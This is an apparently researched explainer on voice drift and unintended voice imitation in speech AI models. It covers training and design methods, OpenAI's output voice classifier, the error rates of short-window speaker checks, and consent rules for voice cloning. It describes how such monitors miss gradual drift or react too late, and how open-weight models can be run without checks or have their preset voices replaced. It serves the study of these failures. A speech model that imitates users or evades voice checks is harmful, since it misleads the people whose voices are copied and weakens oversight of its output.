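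In its developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, Google says that long descriptions of a character or speaking style are the most common cause of voice drift in its newer Gemini 3.8 speech models. It also warns against telling the model to keep its voice steady, because extra text in the prompt increases drift. These models take their voice mainly from an audio reference, and a long written description may compete with it. Google gives no measurements, however, and one developer in the Ballad thread got good results by telling OpenAI's smaller model, using the voice Marin, to keep its accent stable.

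These reports can't show how common the problem is, because people whose assigned voice stays steady have little reason to start a thread. The developer who reported a metallic voice came closest to giving a rate, finding about one recording in ten acceptable, but the failures also included blank audio and changes of pace.

The reports also mix changes of speaker with changes of delivery. A voice that turns from warm to flat may still be recognisably the same speaker, while one that goes from female to male probably is not. The developers could check by comparing embeddings of their recordings with embeddings of the same preset speaking in different styles. If the warm and flat calls were no further apart than those samples are from each other, the change would be in delivery.

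The Hindi case might have the same cause as Chen's. If a developer trained a preset voice mostly on English recordings, the model could have learned to associate Hindi with other speakers. This is only a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the language of its voice recordings. One simple test would be to give each preset the same questions in several languages and compare the resulting voices.

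### Which changes could pass for imitation?

Slow drift is the least likely to sound like the user, because nothing in particular moves it towards that person's voice except the pull that any voice in the context may have on the model. It also takes time, whereas the voice changes abruptly in the GPT-4o recording that OpenAI published. A user who played the start and end of a long answer back to back might notice two different voices, but the second would be unlikely to resemble their own by chance.

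An abrupt switch is easier to mistake for imitation, especially if the new voice matches the user's sex or accent. Suppose a man is talking to an assistant with a female voice, and it switches to a male preset. He knows the voice is wrong and sounds more like his own than before. If he has read about voice copying, he may conclude that the model has copied him.

An automatic test that only measures which of the two voices is closer, like the one Défossez and colleagues used for Moshi, can make the same mistake.

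Slow drift can also eventually cause false positives in such a test. In a long conversation, the model's similarity to its assigned voice might fall from 0.70 to 0.15 while its similarity to the user's voice stays around 0.15. Small random differences would then decide which voice is nearer, and up to half of the late segments could count as imitation even though the model had never moved towards the user's voice. To distinguish drift from imitation, researchers need to track both scores over time. Similarity to the user's voice rises in imitation, whereas in drift it stays roughly level while similarity to the assigned voice falls.

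## How do developers train and design a model to keep one voice?

Developers can train a model on answers in the assigned voice, give it a recording of that voice to continue, or keep the user's voice from reaching the part of the system that produces speech. Each method should make the model less likely to slip out of its assigned voice, but the reasons to expect this come mostly from how the methods work. No developer appears to have measured how often the same model slips into the user's voice with and without one of these methods. Several of them also make it easy to clone a voice deliberately, so companies add rules about which voices their customers may use.

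### Training on answers in the right voice

OpenAI created GPT-4o's preset voices with voice actors and used those voices throughout the spoken part of post-training. In each example, the system message supplied a voice sample, and the model learned to produce an ideal answer in the same voice.

Suppose the system message contains a sample of a woman's voice and the user asks a question in a man's voice. The model could continue either voice, but only the woman's leads to a low loss. Over many such examples, the answer is always in the voice from the system message, regardless of the user's voice, so the model learns to take its voice from the system message.

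Training on users who sound very different from one another helps a model keep one voice. OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of user voices to make the model work equally well for everyone. This also prevents the model from learning a fixed link between one kind of user and one kind of answer. Moshi's developers also varied the user's voice, while keeping a single actor's voice for the model.

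This kind of training makes slips rare more easily than it eliminates them. Let *q* be the total probability that the model gives to codes in the user's voice at some point in its answer. The ideal answer never uses those codes, so they add

−log₂(1 − *q*)

bits to the loss. If *q* is 0.2, the addition is 0.32 bits. If *q* is 0.0001, it is only 0.00014 bits, about 2,200 times less, and the correction that training makes shrinks roughly in proportion to *q*. A model that slips once in 10,000 opportunities therefore gets very little further correction, although a popular product would offer it that many opportunities within seconds.

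The training examples also have to include the situations where slips happen. In the invented example of a turn with a blurred ending, the user's voice had a probability of 0.198, almost all of it from the possibility that the user was still talking. If more training made the model ten times less likely to use the user's voice once it had begun answering, the total would still be 0.198. To reduce it, developers would need examples in which a cough, a fragment or near-silence comes before an answer in the preset voice. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used such examples.

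The training also does not remove GPT-4o's ability to clone voices. The model can produce the right answers by copying whatever voice is in the system message, which it already learned to do in pre-training. A different sample would then produce a different voice, and the main protection is that OpenAI, not the user, chooses the sample. With only a few preset voices, the model could instead learn to recognise each one and reproduce it from memory, relying less on general copying. OpenAI could test which method GPT-4o uses by giving it a sample of a voice that was not used in post-training.

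OpenAI did not publish how this training affected imitation, although it published such results for other behaviours. For instance, an early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker from their voice in 83% of cases, and the released version did so in 98%. OpenAI has not described any training on preset voices for GPT-Live.

### A voice sample in the model's own channel

Nvidia's PersonaPlex is a more detailed example of how developers can use a voice sample. Roy and colleagues started from Moshi's trained weights, aiming to build a full-duplex model that could take on any voice and any role, such as a bank's customer service agent. Like Moshi, PersonaPlex has separate channels for its own audio, its own text and the user's audio. Before a conversation begins, the developer fills these channels with a two-part prompt.

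| Channel | Voice prompt | Role prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's audio | Short recording of the assigned voice | Silence | Model's speech |
| Model's text | Padding | Description of the role | Text of the model's speech |
| User's audio | 440 Hz tone | 440 Hz tone | User's speech |

The recording of the assigned voice goes where the model's own speech normally goes. When the conversation starts, the model appears to have already been talking in that voice and only has to continue. The recording also gives the model an example of its own voice before the user speaks. MOSS-TTS used the same placement in its Continuation setting.

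Roy and colleagues played a steady tone in the user's channel, at the pitch orchestras tune to, to make the conditioning stable. The tone contains no voice that could compete with the sample, and it is easy to distinguish from anything a user would say. The researchers did not report what happens without it, so its contribution is unknown. Special markers show where the prompt ends, and the order of the prompt's two parts made no difference to performance.

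During training, the loss covered only the conversation after the prompt, so the model did not learn to predict the voice sample and tone in the prompt, which it never has to generate. To achieve a low loss, the model had to speak in the sample's voice. The researchers prepared 26,296 voice samples and set aside 2,630 of them for testing, so the model could not succeed just by memorising a few voices.

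The main training set was 2,250 hours of synthetic conversation, and training took six hours on eight graphics processors. In tests, speaker similarity between the voice prompt and PersonaPlex's speech averaged 0.57, compared with 0.54 when the model was trained on a quarter of the data. One likely reason the smaller set worked almost as well is that Moshi had learned to continue many different voices in pre-training, before its developers restricted it to one, so PersonaPlex mainly had to learn when to use this skill.

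The version that Nvidia released scored 0.65. Roy and colleagues attribute the improvement to a speech synthesiser, Chatterbox, that kept each speaker's voice more consistent in the training conversations. This is plausible, because a model trained on answers in a wavering voice learns to reproduce the wavering. But the released version differed in other ways, including 1,217 hours of real telephone conversations in its training data, so the synthesiser may not explain all of the improvement.

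For comparison, Moshi scored 0.10, Qwen2.5-Omni 0.07, Freeze-Omni 0.05 and Google's Gemini 0.00. These are weak baselines because all four models had fixed voices. Moshi speaks in its one actor's voice whichever recording the researchers choose as the target, so its score mostly reflects how much that actor sounds like an average stranger. A model could keep its fixed voice perfectly and still score close to zero. As expected, the comparison shows only that PersonaPlex follows its voice prompt and the others don't.

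A more informative comparison would have included a speech synthesiser given the same voice prompts, to show how well other cloning systems do, and pairs of real recordings of the same people, to show what counts as a very good score on this embedding model. To study imitation, the researchers would also have to compare PersonaPlex's speech with the user's voice. The user's audio still enters the same network at every step, as it does in Moshi, so the voice prompt gives the model a competing voice to follow but doesn't block the user's.

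The training conversations were also at most 164 seconds long. In a longer conversation, the sample is further back in the context than it ever was in training, and the similarity scores do not show whether the voice stays consistent.

Roy and colleagues present voice cloning as a feature of PersonaPlex. Whoever runs the model can put a recording of anyone in its audio channel, and the test voices were all new to the model. Because the copying that keeps the assigned voice steady also lets the model clone other people's voices, any restriction on whose voice it copies has to come from outside the model. Nvidia has published the weights, so other people can run the model without such a restriction.

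### Removing the voice from the speech tokens

Another approach is to change what reaches the part of the system that makes the sound. The strictest of the recent designs is *SLAM-Omni* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a small spoken dialogue model from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder of a speech recogniser, Whisper, turns the user's latest message into a series of internal features.
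2. A language model reads these features and generates text together with speech tokens, which carry the content of the answer but are meant to carry little of any speaker's voice.
3. A separate network combines the tokens with a speaker prompt, a recording of the desired voice, and produces a spectrogram, which describes how strong each pitch is at each moment.
4. A final network turns the spectrogram into sound.

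The user's audio never goes directly to the last two networks. Any trace of the user's voice has to pass through the speech tokens, which sets a limit on how much of it can reach the output:

I(user's voice; output) ≤ I(user's voice; speech tokens).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds as long as the speaker prompt is independent of the user. If the tokens contained no information about the user's voice, the output couldn't either, even when the language model mixed up whose turn it was. The model might still generate words the user would have said, but in the assigned voice.

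The right-hand side is unlikely to be zero in practice, because speech tokens can carry rhythm, speaking rate and perhaps some accent, and a listener may recognise a person partly by these. Such tokens can still lose most of a voice, as GLM-4-Voice's did in the Xiaomi team's comparison. That result may not apply to SLAM-Omni, which uses different tokens, taken from the synthesiser CosyVoice.

SLAM-Omni's design should also limit drift. The language model has only its speech tokens in context, which carry little information about the voice, and the same speaker prompt guides the sound throughout.

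SLAM-Omni also keeps earlier turns of the conversation only as text, because long audio token sequences take a lot of compute to train on and fill up the context. The model therefore has audio from only the user's current message. This should prevent most of the build-up of information about the user's identity that Kuzmin and colleagues measured in other models.

With tokens that leave out acoustic detail, the model loses information about how people sounded. If a user says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice and then asks about the weather, the history contains only the words "I'm fine". The model's answer may also be less expressive, because these tokens can't specify a whisper or a laugh well.

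The design also makes deliberate cloning simpler. Chen and colleagues advertise the speaker prompt as a way for users to choose any voice for a personal assistant or a game character. A user who wants to hear their own voice only has to supply a recording of it.

### A separate speech generator

Qwen3-Omni separates its Thinker and Talker less strictly. A speaker ID selects the Talker's voice, but information about how the user sounds can still reach the output through the Thinker's hidden states. That information could also let the model respond to the user's tone. Giving the Talker only text would block it, but would also make the system close to a cascade.

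The path seems to cause little trouble in the released model, which kept its preset voice when Chen asked it spoken questions. Chen also showed where the model stores that voice by training small sets of additional weights on new speakers. Weights for the Talker's main network alone were enough to give it a new voice. When Chen trained only the smaller module that fills in the remaining codes of each frame, the English voice had a similarity of 0.88 to the target, compared with about 0.96 in the other runs.

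A voice stored in a model's weights doesn't need a sample in the context, but further training can replace it. About two and a half minutes of speech per speaker and a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory were enough. The speaker IDs were also poorly separated, because they all share the same Talker weights. After training on two new voices, the model used those voices even when Chen selected the original presets Chelsie and Aiden. Anyone with a short recording can therefore change an open model's preset voices.

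*FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open dialogue model with personalised voices. The model, Chroma, combines such a generator with a voice prompt. Its Reasoner, based on Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker, processes the user's speech and writes the answer. The Backbone then generates the first audio code of each frame, and a smaller network adds the other seven. A few seconds of reference audio and their transcript, placed at the start of the Backbone's input, set the voice.

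The Backbone also receives the Reasoner's hidden states, because the developers want the rhythm and intonation of the user's speech to inform the answer. Chroma thus keeps the expressive response that SLAM-Omni partly gives up, but the user's voice could also influence the output through these hidden states. The training should prevent imitation. The developers synthesised every target answer in the voice of the reference audio and kept the Reasoner unchanged, so the Backbone had to learn to take the voice from the reference and other things from the hidden states.

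Chroma scored 0.81 for similarity to the reference voice, above a human baseline of 0.73. Two real recordings of one person can differ in mood, microphone and room, but a clone can copy all three from its reference. An embedding model may give the clone a higher similarity score for this, so beating the baseline does not mean that Chroma sounds more like a person than that person does. Chroma's audio also had a higher sampling rate than the other systems compared, which the developers believe helped preserve the voices.

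More importantly for imitation, this was a cloning test that followed a protocol for speech synthesisers, so it shows how well Chroma copies a voice it is supposed to copy. A test of the remaining path would pair a reference voice with a very different user voice and measure whether the answers move towards the user's voice when the question is noisy or incomplete.

### Adding full-duplex ability without losing the voice

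Developers often want to improve a model that already has a good voice, but doing so can damage the voice. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, converted two turn-based models, Qwen3-Omni and LLaMA-Omni 2, into full-duplex models. The converted models process the conversation in chunks, which can be as short as 80 milliseconds for Qwen3-Omni. In each chunk, they take in the user's new audio and their own audio from the previous chunk.

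One way to protect the voice would be to freeze the Talker, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only the Thinker. Chen says D2 did this, but D2's own list of trained modules shows that it froze only parts of the Talker, along with the decoder that turns codes into sound. Chang and colleagues trained additional weights for the Talker's attention layers and for the module that predicts the remaining codes, and fully retrained the layers that read and choose codes.

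Developers have a good reason not to freeze everything when they adapt a turn-based Talker to full-duplex speech. The Talker has learned to finish its sentences, and it now has to learn to stop mid-word when the user interrupts. Freezing it would not guarantee a stable voice either, because it works from the Thinker's hidden states. If training changes those, even an unchanged Talker receives input unlike anything it was trained on.

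Chang and colleagues relied on training data instead. They synthesised all the model's training answers in one voice, with the stated aim of keeping its output voice consistent, and gave the users 904 different voices. OpenAI and Moshi's developers also used one voice for the model and many for the users.

The user's sound can still reach the Talker in the converted Qwen3-Omni, though through a narrower path than one might expect. While the model is speaking, the Talker receives the current text and its own previous audio codes. It receives the Thinker's hidden states only while the model is silent, but those states stay in its memory, so states from when the user was talking could still affect the next answer. The same encoder also processes both the model's speech and the user's, and a learned label marks which is which for the Thinker.

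No published result shows how well this worked. An automatic rating of speech quality rose slightly after Qwen3-Omni was converted (from 4.46 to 4.54) and fell after LLaMA-Omni 2 was converted (from 4.43 to 4.16), but speech in the wrong voice can also get a high rating. For the Qwen3-Omni test, the researchers selected the preset voice Chelsie, even though the training answers were all in the synthesiser's voice. A speaker similarity score would show which of these two voices the converted model uses and whether it keeps that voice.

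### Settings that affect the voice during a conversation

Some choices about a running product also affect how well the model keeps one voice. One is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely codes. If *p* is a code's original probability, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose the model has only two codes to choose from, one in the assigned voice with a probability of 0.999 and one in the user's voice with a probability of 0.001. At a temperature of 0.8, it picks the user's voice about once in 5,600 choices. At 1.2, it does so about once in 317, or about 18 times as often.

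OpenAI used to let developers set the temperature anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2 in its Realtime API, the interface through which other companies use its speech models. It removed the setting from the main version of the API in 2025. *Developer notes on the Realtime API*, by OpenAI's Bakkum (2025), states that higher temperatures cause faults in the audio and that low ones don't make the answers predictable. Bakkum recommends 0.8 and does not mention whether the faults include wrong voices.

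The Realtime API also began to discard some audio tokens once a transcript was available. The purpose was to save space, as in SLAM-Omni, but the change may also leave less of the user's voice in the context. Bakkum does not specify whose audio the API discards. If the discarded tokens include the model's own speech, the model also loses examples of the assigned voice, which could make drift worse.

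Developers can have the model speak up when a user has been silent for a while, for example to ask whether they are still there, but this feature could make imitation more likely. To prompt the model, the system adds an empty audio message to the conversation and requests an answer. This message closely resembles the short, often inaudible messages that OpenAI linked to some cases of imitation in 2024. There is no report that the feature causes imitation, but developers could easily test for it by generating hundreds of empty messages, without having to record anyone.

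*Realtime conversations*, OpenAI's guide to the API, states that a developer also can't change the voice once the model has produced any audio in a session. OpenAI likewise requires a new session to change the voice of GPT-Live. It doesn't explain the restriction, but a plausible reason is that the model's earlier speech acts as a voice prompt, which would conflict with the new voice.

### Preset lists, custom voices and consent

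The methods described so far affect what a model is likely to do. Product rules determine which voices a customer can request, and these rules have loosened since 2024. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice mode, it allowed only preset voices. ChatGPT still offers only preset voices, nine of them, which OpenAI remastered for GPT-Live, but companies that build on the models now have more freedom.

| Product | Preset voices | New voice from a description | New voice from a recording |
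|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's voice mode | Nine | No | No |
| OpenAI's Realtime API | Ten | No | Approved customers, with recorded consent |
| GPT-Live for developers | A larger list with more accents and languages | All customers | Approved customers, with recorded consent |
| Google's Gemini Live API | 30 | No, but instructions can change tone and accent | Yes, from 10 to 20 seconds of speech |

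OpenAI requires two recordings to create a voice from a real person. In one, the speaker reads a set sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and agree to its use. OpenAI rejects the recording if the speaker departs from the script. The other is a sample of the same speaker's voice, up to a minute long, for the model to imitate. An organisation can create at most 20 of these voices. OpenAI limits the feature to approved customers, which it says is to ensure safe use.

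The matching requirement prevents a customer from submitting a recording of their own consent with a sample of someone else's voice. It is weaker evidence that the voice's owner agreed, because another cloning system could generate the consent sentence in that voice. OpenAI's instructions do not mention a check for synthetic speech, though the company may run one without saying so.

Voices made from a written description need no consent recording because no particular person supplies the sound. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for the voice of a named person, public figure, fictional character or child. It also warns that the resulting voices may not be unique, so one could resemble a real person's by accident.

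For these voices, OpenAI recommends repeating the description in the instructions for each conversation, but Google says long descriptions cause voice drift in its speech synthesis models. Both could be right, because the models differ and OpenAI's sample description is only a sentence or two long. A developer who switches from one company to the other should test the voice again rather than reuse the old instructions.

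Google's interface for live conversation is more permissive about recordings. According to Google Cloud's *Configure language and voice*, a developer includes a sample of 10 to 20 seconds when opening a session, and Gemini replicates the voice for that session. The developer doesn't have to upload or train anything in advance. The guide describes no consent recording, although Google's terms may impose conditions. An app could in principle record a user for 15 seconds and then open a session where Gemini answers in that user's voice.

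None of these rules can stop unintended imitation, because a model that slips into the user's voice does not select it from a list. A short preset list helps indirectly, because the developer can train the model on a small set of voices and a separate program can check the output against them. Custom voices complicate that check, since the correct voice may be one that a customer created very recently.

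## How well can a check on the output catch a wrong voice?

Training makes slips rarer but doesn't rule them out, so a developer can add a separate program that checks the model's voice while it speaks. OpenAI built one for GPT-4o, and in its 2024 tests the program caught every deviation the company considered meaningful. The number of harmless conversations the program ended is much less clear. If imitation is as rare as OpenAI suggested, most of the conversations it ended may have been false alarms.

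### How a streaming check works

OpenAI described its output voice classifier only briefly. It ran alongside GPT-4o as the model generated audio, and blocked the output if the speaker didn't match the chosen preset voice. OpenAI did not publish the classifier's design, but the standard method for this kind of task has four steps:

1. Take the most recent stretch of generated audio, called a window, such as the last two seconds.
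2. Compute a speaker embedding from it.
3. Compute the speaker similarity between this embedding and a stored embedding of the assigned voice.
4. Stop the output if the similarity is below a threshold. Otherwise, move the window forward by a fraction of a second and repeat.

In *Target Speaker Identification*, Burke (2026) built a similar system that hearing aids could use to amplify one chosen person. It splits the incoming sound by speaker, then compares each speaker with a recording of the target. In 17 test episodes, its median accuracy was above 90%, and it correctly rejected 95% to 98% of the 100-millisecond slices in which the target was not speaking. Some of those slices were probably silent, which would make them easy to reject. A check on a speech-output model can skip the splitting step because the model's audio is already separate from the user's.

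A developer with a fixed list of voices could instead train a classifier to recognise each preset. This might be more accurate, since the developer can generate as much speech in each preset as it likes, but the classifier would need more training for every new voice, while the embedding method needs only one more stored embedding. That difference matters more now that OpenAI offers custom voices to some companies.

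OpenAI's description also mixes two rules: detecting any voice outside the approved list, and detecting any voice other than the chosen preset. The first rule would miss a switch from one preset to another. OpenAI's test included clips in other preset voices, so it probably used the second rule.

### Short windows cause more mistakes

A person says only a syllable or two in half a second, so the embedding depends heavily on which sounds those were. In *FineSpeaker*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in their own embedding model, which is designed for short windows, and in seven others. The table shows some of the equal error rates, the rates at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

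| Embedding model and recordings | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, mostly English | 18.6% | 7.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| FineSpeaker, mostly English | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| FineSpeaker, mostly English, harder pairs | 12.7% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| FineSpeaker, Chinese | 21.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 7.6% |

The harder pairs consist of people of the same sex and nationality, so they suggest how well a check would work when the user's voice resembles the assigned one. At two seconds, the error rate for these pairs is about twice as high. The Chinese recordings come from many genres, including drama and singing, so their high error rates may be due more to changes in style than to the language. An assistant that can whisper and sing would pose the same difficulty.

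Developers also have to match the embedding model to the length of the window. In *Beyond Short Segments*, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) started from a standard system with an equal error rate of 2.4% on three-second clips and 18.4% on one-second clips. Their version for short speech cut the one-second rate to 8.3% but raised the three-second rate to 3.2%. In *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025), adding synthetic speech improved performance on clips under two seconds by about 15%.

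Results on real phone calls are far worse. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (Gautam, 2026) tested whether a voice assistant could distinguish its caller from a television or a colleague in the background. Gautam used the first 15 seconds of each of 400 customer calls as the reference and inserted another real speaker's voice into later silences. With less than a second of speech, the four better models had equal error rates of 29% to 30%.

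An output check should do much better than Gautam's models, which had to identify callers over the phone, often from a single "yes" or "okay". The check works on the speech model's own clean audio, but it needs to receive that audio before other software alters it. Filtering the audio with a noise remover called DeepFilterNet raised the better models' error rates by 2 to 5 percentage points, probably because it smoothed away details that distinguish voices.

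Gautam also found that ECAPA-TDNN had an error rate of 29.8% on the constructed calls and 51.3% on live traffic, which is no better than chance. A developer therefore can't choose an embedding model from published benchmark scores alone and has to test it on the product's own audio.

### How much of the wrong voice a user hears

Suppose the model's voice switches abruptly. For a moment the window still contains mostly the assigned voice, so the check can't react at once. The user hears at most about

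*fW* + *h* + *c* − *b*

seconds of the wrong voice. Here *W* is the length of the window, *f* is the share of it that must be in the new voice to trigger an alarm, *h* is the time between checks, *c* is the computing time, and *b* is how much audio the system holds back before playing it. If the result is negative, the user hears none.

Suppose a check runs every 0.25 seconds on a two-second window of audio, takes 0.05 seconds to compute, and triggers an alarm once 60% of the window is in the wrong voice. If no audio is held back, the user could hear 1.5 seconds of the wrong voice, enough for several words. Shortening the window to one second reduces this to 0.9 seconds, but FineSpeaker's equal error rate is more than twice as high at one second as at two.

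The system could hold back 1.5 seconds of audio so that the user never hears the wrong voice. For a model that answers in 0.32 seconds on average, as GPT-4o does, this could increase the wait to 1.82 seconds. The added wait is shorter if the model generates speech faster than it plays, because the audio is then ready to check sooner. A full-duplex model such as Moshi generates each frame just before playing it, so its added wait can't be shortened this way.

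A long conversation also gives the check many chances to raise a false alarm. Ten minutes of the model's speech contain 300 separate two-second windows. At a false alarm rate of 1.7% per window, about five would trigger an alarm even if the voice never changed. If the windows were independent, a false alarm would end more than 99% of such conversations early.

The developer could lower the threshold, but the check would then miss more real deviations. Another option is to require three alarms in a row. Three consecutive false alarms have a probability of about 0.017³, or 0.000005, which lowers the risk over the whole ten minutes to roughly 0.15%. This estimate assumes independent windows, but they are not really independent, because a model that whispers for ten seconds could trigger five false alarms in a row. Waiting for three alarms also means the user could hear six seconds of the wrong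 voice. Gautam likewise calls combining scores across a call the natural remedy for short windows, but did not test it.

### Choosing a threshold for a synthetic voice

The right threshold depends on the embedding model. On Gautam's live calls, the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error ranged from 0.28 to 0.40 even among the models that worked reasonably well.

For a speech-output model, a more useful baseline would be its own correct output in many languages and styles. The preset voice is a synthetic version of the voice actor's, so it may score lower against the actor's recordings than those recordings score against one another. A threshold based on the recordings alone could therefore stop the model even when it is using the correct voice.

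The choice of embedding model can also determine which deviations are visible. Kunešová and colleagues measured how close the output of three speech synthesisers came to the target speakers. With the embedding models ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet, one synthesiser was consistently further from the target than the others, often by a large margin. With the other two models, all three synthesisers were about equally close. Running two different embedding models and stopping when either detects a mismatch might catch more deviations, but it would also mean stopping for either model's false alarms.

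### What OpenAI's scores cover

OpenAI reported that its classifier's precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. Its recall, the share of real deviations from the assigned voice that it caught, was 1.0 in both cases. OpenAI also wrote that its system caught "100% of meaningful deviations" in internal tests.

The test material included clips in other preset voices, clips in which the model used a voice from its prompt, and clips of various human voices. The clips with a voice from the prompt are the most relevant to unintended imitation. The others may be easier to classify, because a clip entirely in an unrelated voice gives the classifier plenty of evidence.

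OpenAI did not say how many clips of each kind it used. If the classifier caught all of 100 clips with a voice from the prompt, its true recall for such cases could still be as low as 97%, at 95% confidence. With ten clips, it could be as low as 74%.

OpenAI also did not define "meaningful". It could mean a change that listeners would notice, or one large enough for a computer to identify a different speaker, and these definitions can conflict. Chen and colleagues compared embeddings with listeners' ratings. When they shrank one model's embedding from 192 numbers to three, its agreement with the listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74. But the models with such small embeddings became bad at telling people apart, with equal error rates of 13% to 37%. Under either definition, leaving out borderline clips would make a recall of 100% easier to reach.

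A check is likely to fail in borderline cases, such as when the user sounds like the assigned voice or the output falls halfway between the two voices. OpenAI gave no separate results for these cases. The system could also compare the output with the user's voice and flag any sudden increase in similarity. This would help with partial imitation, but it would require computing a speaker embedding for every user, which many people would consider intrusive.

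OpenAI reports the classifier's scores "over a conversation", which seems to mean that an alarm at any point counts as a catch. A classifier could then have perfect recall even if users heard five seconds of their own voice before it reacted. This would reconcile OpenAI's result with ChatGPT users' reports of hearing themselves. OpenAI did not publish how quickly the classifier reacted.

### False alarms when imitation is rare

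A precision of 0.96 sounds as if only one stop in 25 is a mistake. That holds only if deviations are as common in real use as they were in the test. The false alarm rate among normal conversations is

*F* = *R* × (1/*P* − 1) × *D*/(1 − *D*),

where *P* is precision, *R* is recall and *D* is the share of test cases that contained a deviation.

OpenAI did not publish *D*. If it was one half, a test with 100 deviations would also have 100 normal cases. The classifier caught all the deviations, so a precision of 0.96 implies about 4.2 false alarms among those normal cases, a rate of 4.2%. If one real conversation in 1,000 contains a deviation, the classifier would correctly stop one conversation in 1,000 and wrongly stop about 42, so about 2% of its stops would be correct.

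The result would change a great deal if deviations made up a smaller share of the test. All figures in the table are based on a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96.

| Deviations in the test | Implied false alarm rate | Correct stops if 1 in 1,000 conversations has a deviation | Correct stops if 1 in 100,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 70% | 2.3% |

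The first row probably overstates how often the released product raises false alarms. At a rate of 4.2%, the check would wrongly end about one normal conversation in 24, and a company would probably notice and fix that. OpenAI may have filled its test with difficult normal clips, such as laughter or strong emotion, that are rarer in everyday use. It may also have used a different threshold in the product. But real users could produce situations that the test did not include, so the deployed rate could be higher than any of these figures.

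The check may be worth having even if most of the conversations it stops are harmless. If one in 1,000 conversations has a deviation and the false alarm rate is 0.46%, the product ends about five harmless conversations for each deviation it stops. Many developers would accept that to keep a model from speaking in a customer's voice.

How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on what the system does next. OpenAI's 2024 system ended the conversation. A developer could instead mute the answer, delete the suspicious audio from the context and have the model try again, so a false alarm would cause only a short pause. Deleting the audio matters because a model tends to continue the voice in its own latest frames. For GPT-Live, OpenAI describes responses to unsafe content that range from steering an answer to ending the conversation, but does not say which, if any, apply to a wrong voice.

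### Why other languages may cause more stops

OpenAI said it was working on the possible extra disconnections in languages other than English, which it called a product quality and usability problem.

The published scores suggest only a modest difference between English and other languages. If half the cases in each test were deviations, a precision of 0.95 implies a false alarm rate of 5.3% in other languages, compared with 4.2% in English. But the other languages share a single score, so the rate could vary widely between, say, Spanish and Thai. The two tests may also have had different shares of deviations, in which case their precision scores would not be comparable.

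One possible cause is that speaker embeddings encode language as well as identity. Gautam found that the first 92 of the 192 numbers in a TitaNet embedding worked as well as all 192 for a group of callers who were mostly men speaking Hindi. The remaining numbers seemed to reflect mainly traits these callers shared, such as language and sex, although Gautam did not establish what each number represented. If OpenAI's classifier compared a preset voice's Hindi speech with an English reference, the change of language alone could have lowered the similarity score. Storing a separate reference for each language would be a simple remedy.

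### Drift that never crosses the threshold

A check designed for abrupt switches can miss gradual drift. Suppose the assigned voice normally scores 0.70 and the threshold is 0.45, low enough that whispering and laughter don't set off an alarm. Over half an hour, the score could fall to 0.50 without an alarm, although a listener who compared the beginning with the end might hear two different people. The average decline that Kim and colleagues measured in Moshi's voice would not have crossed such a threshold either.

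Raising the threshold would catch the drift but also stop more normal speech. Huang and colleagues got poor results from a fixed threshold even on recordings made to contain a change of speaker.

A better method is to add up small shortfalls over time, as factories do when they monitor a machine that is slowly going out of adjustment. After each window with similarity *s*, the check updates a running total:

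new total = max(0, old total + 0.65 − *s*).

While the voice scores around 0.70, the total stays near zero. If the score settles at 0.60, each window adds 0.05, and the total reaches a limit of 1.0 after 20 windows, or 40 seconds with separate two-second windows. A brief whisper that scores 0.50 adds only 0.15, which later windows soon cancel. Because this test is slow, a developer would also run the ordinary threshold to catch abrupt switches.

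Ending the conversation would be excessive for most drift. Giving the model its voice sample again might be enough to correct it, and the user might never notice.

### Models that anyone can run

OpenAI can put a check between its model and the public because all the audio passes through its servers. Developers of models with public weights, such as Moshi and PersonaPlex, can't do this because an output check is a separate program. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use one, where to set the threshold and what to do after an alarm.

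The check can use a small, freely available model. TitaNet-Small, which had the lowest error rate on Gautam's live calls, has 6.4 million parameters, compared with about seven billion for Moshi. A company that uses an open speech model for customer service could add such a check to protect its callers from accidental imitation.

The same check does nothing against someone who wants to copy a voice, because that person can leave it out. If they kept it and made the victim's voice the assigned one, it would raise an alarm only when the model stopped sounding like the victim.

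## What harm can a copied voice do, and what do preset voices prevent?

When a model accidentally imitates a user's voice, the harm falls mainly on that user, who may be alarmed, lose trust in the product, or end up with a recording of words they never said. Someone who clones a voice deliberately can use it to steal money or attribute false statements to another person. In its report on GPT-4o, OpenAI distinguished these two cases but addressed both by allowing only preset voices. This stops a product's users from cloning voices with it, but criminals can still clone them with other tools.

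### When the model slips by accident

A user who hears an assistant speak in their own voice may well suspect that the company has stored a copy of it. The imitation alone doesn't show this, because the user's speech is already in the model's context and a model's hidden states can contain information about who is speaking. Even if nobody else hears the imitation, the user may object because they agreed only to talk to the assistant. A person in the background whose voice is copied has even more reason to object, since they may not have agreed to anything.

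Recordings could cause more lasting trouble. Suppose a customer calls a bank's voice assistant, and the model says "Yes, go ahead" in the customer's voice. If the bank keeps the two sides on separate tracks, anyone can check which side the words came from. If it keeps only a mixed recording, a later listener would probably attribute the words to the customer, and so would software that identifies speakers by voice. One ChatGPT user has reported hearing their own voice say something they had never said.

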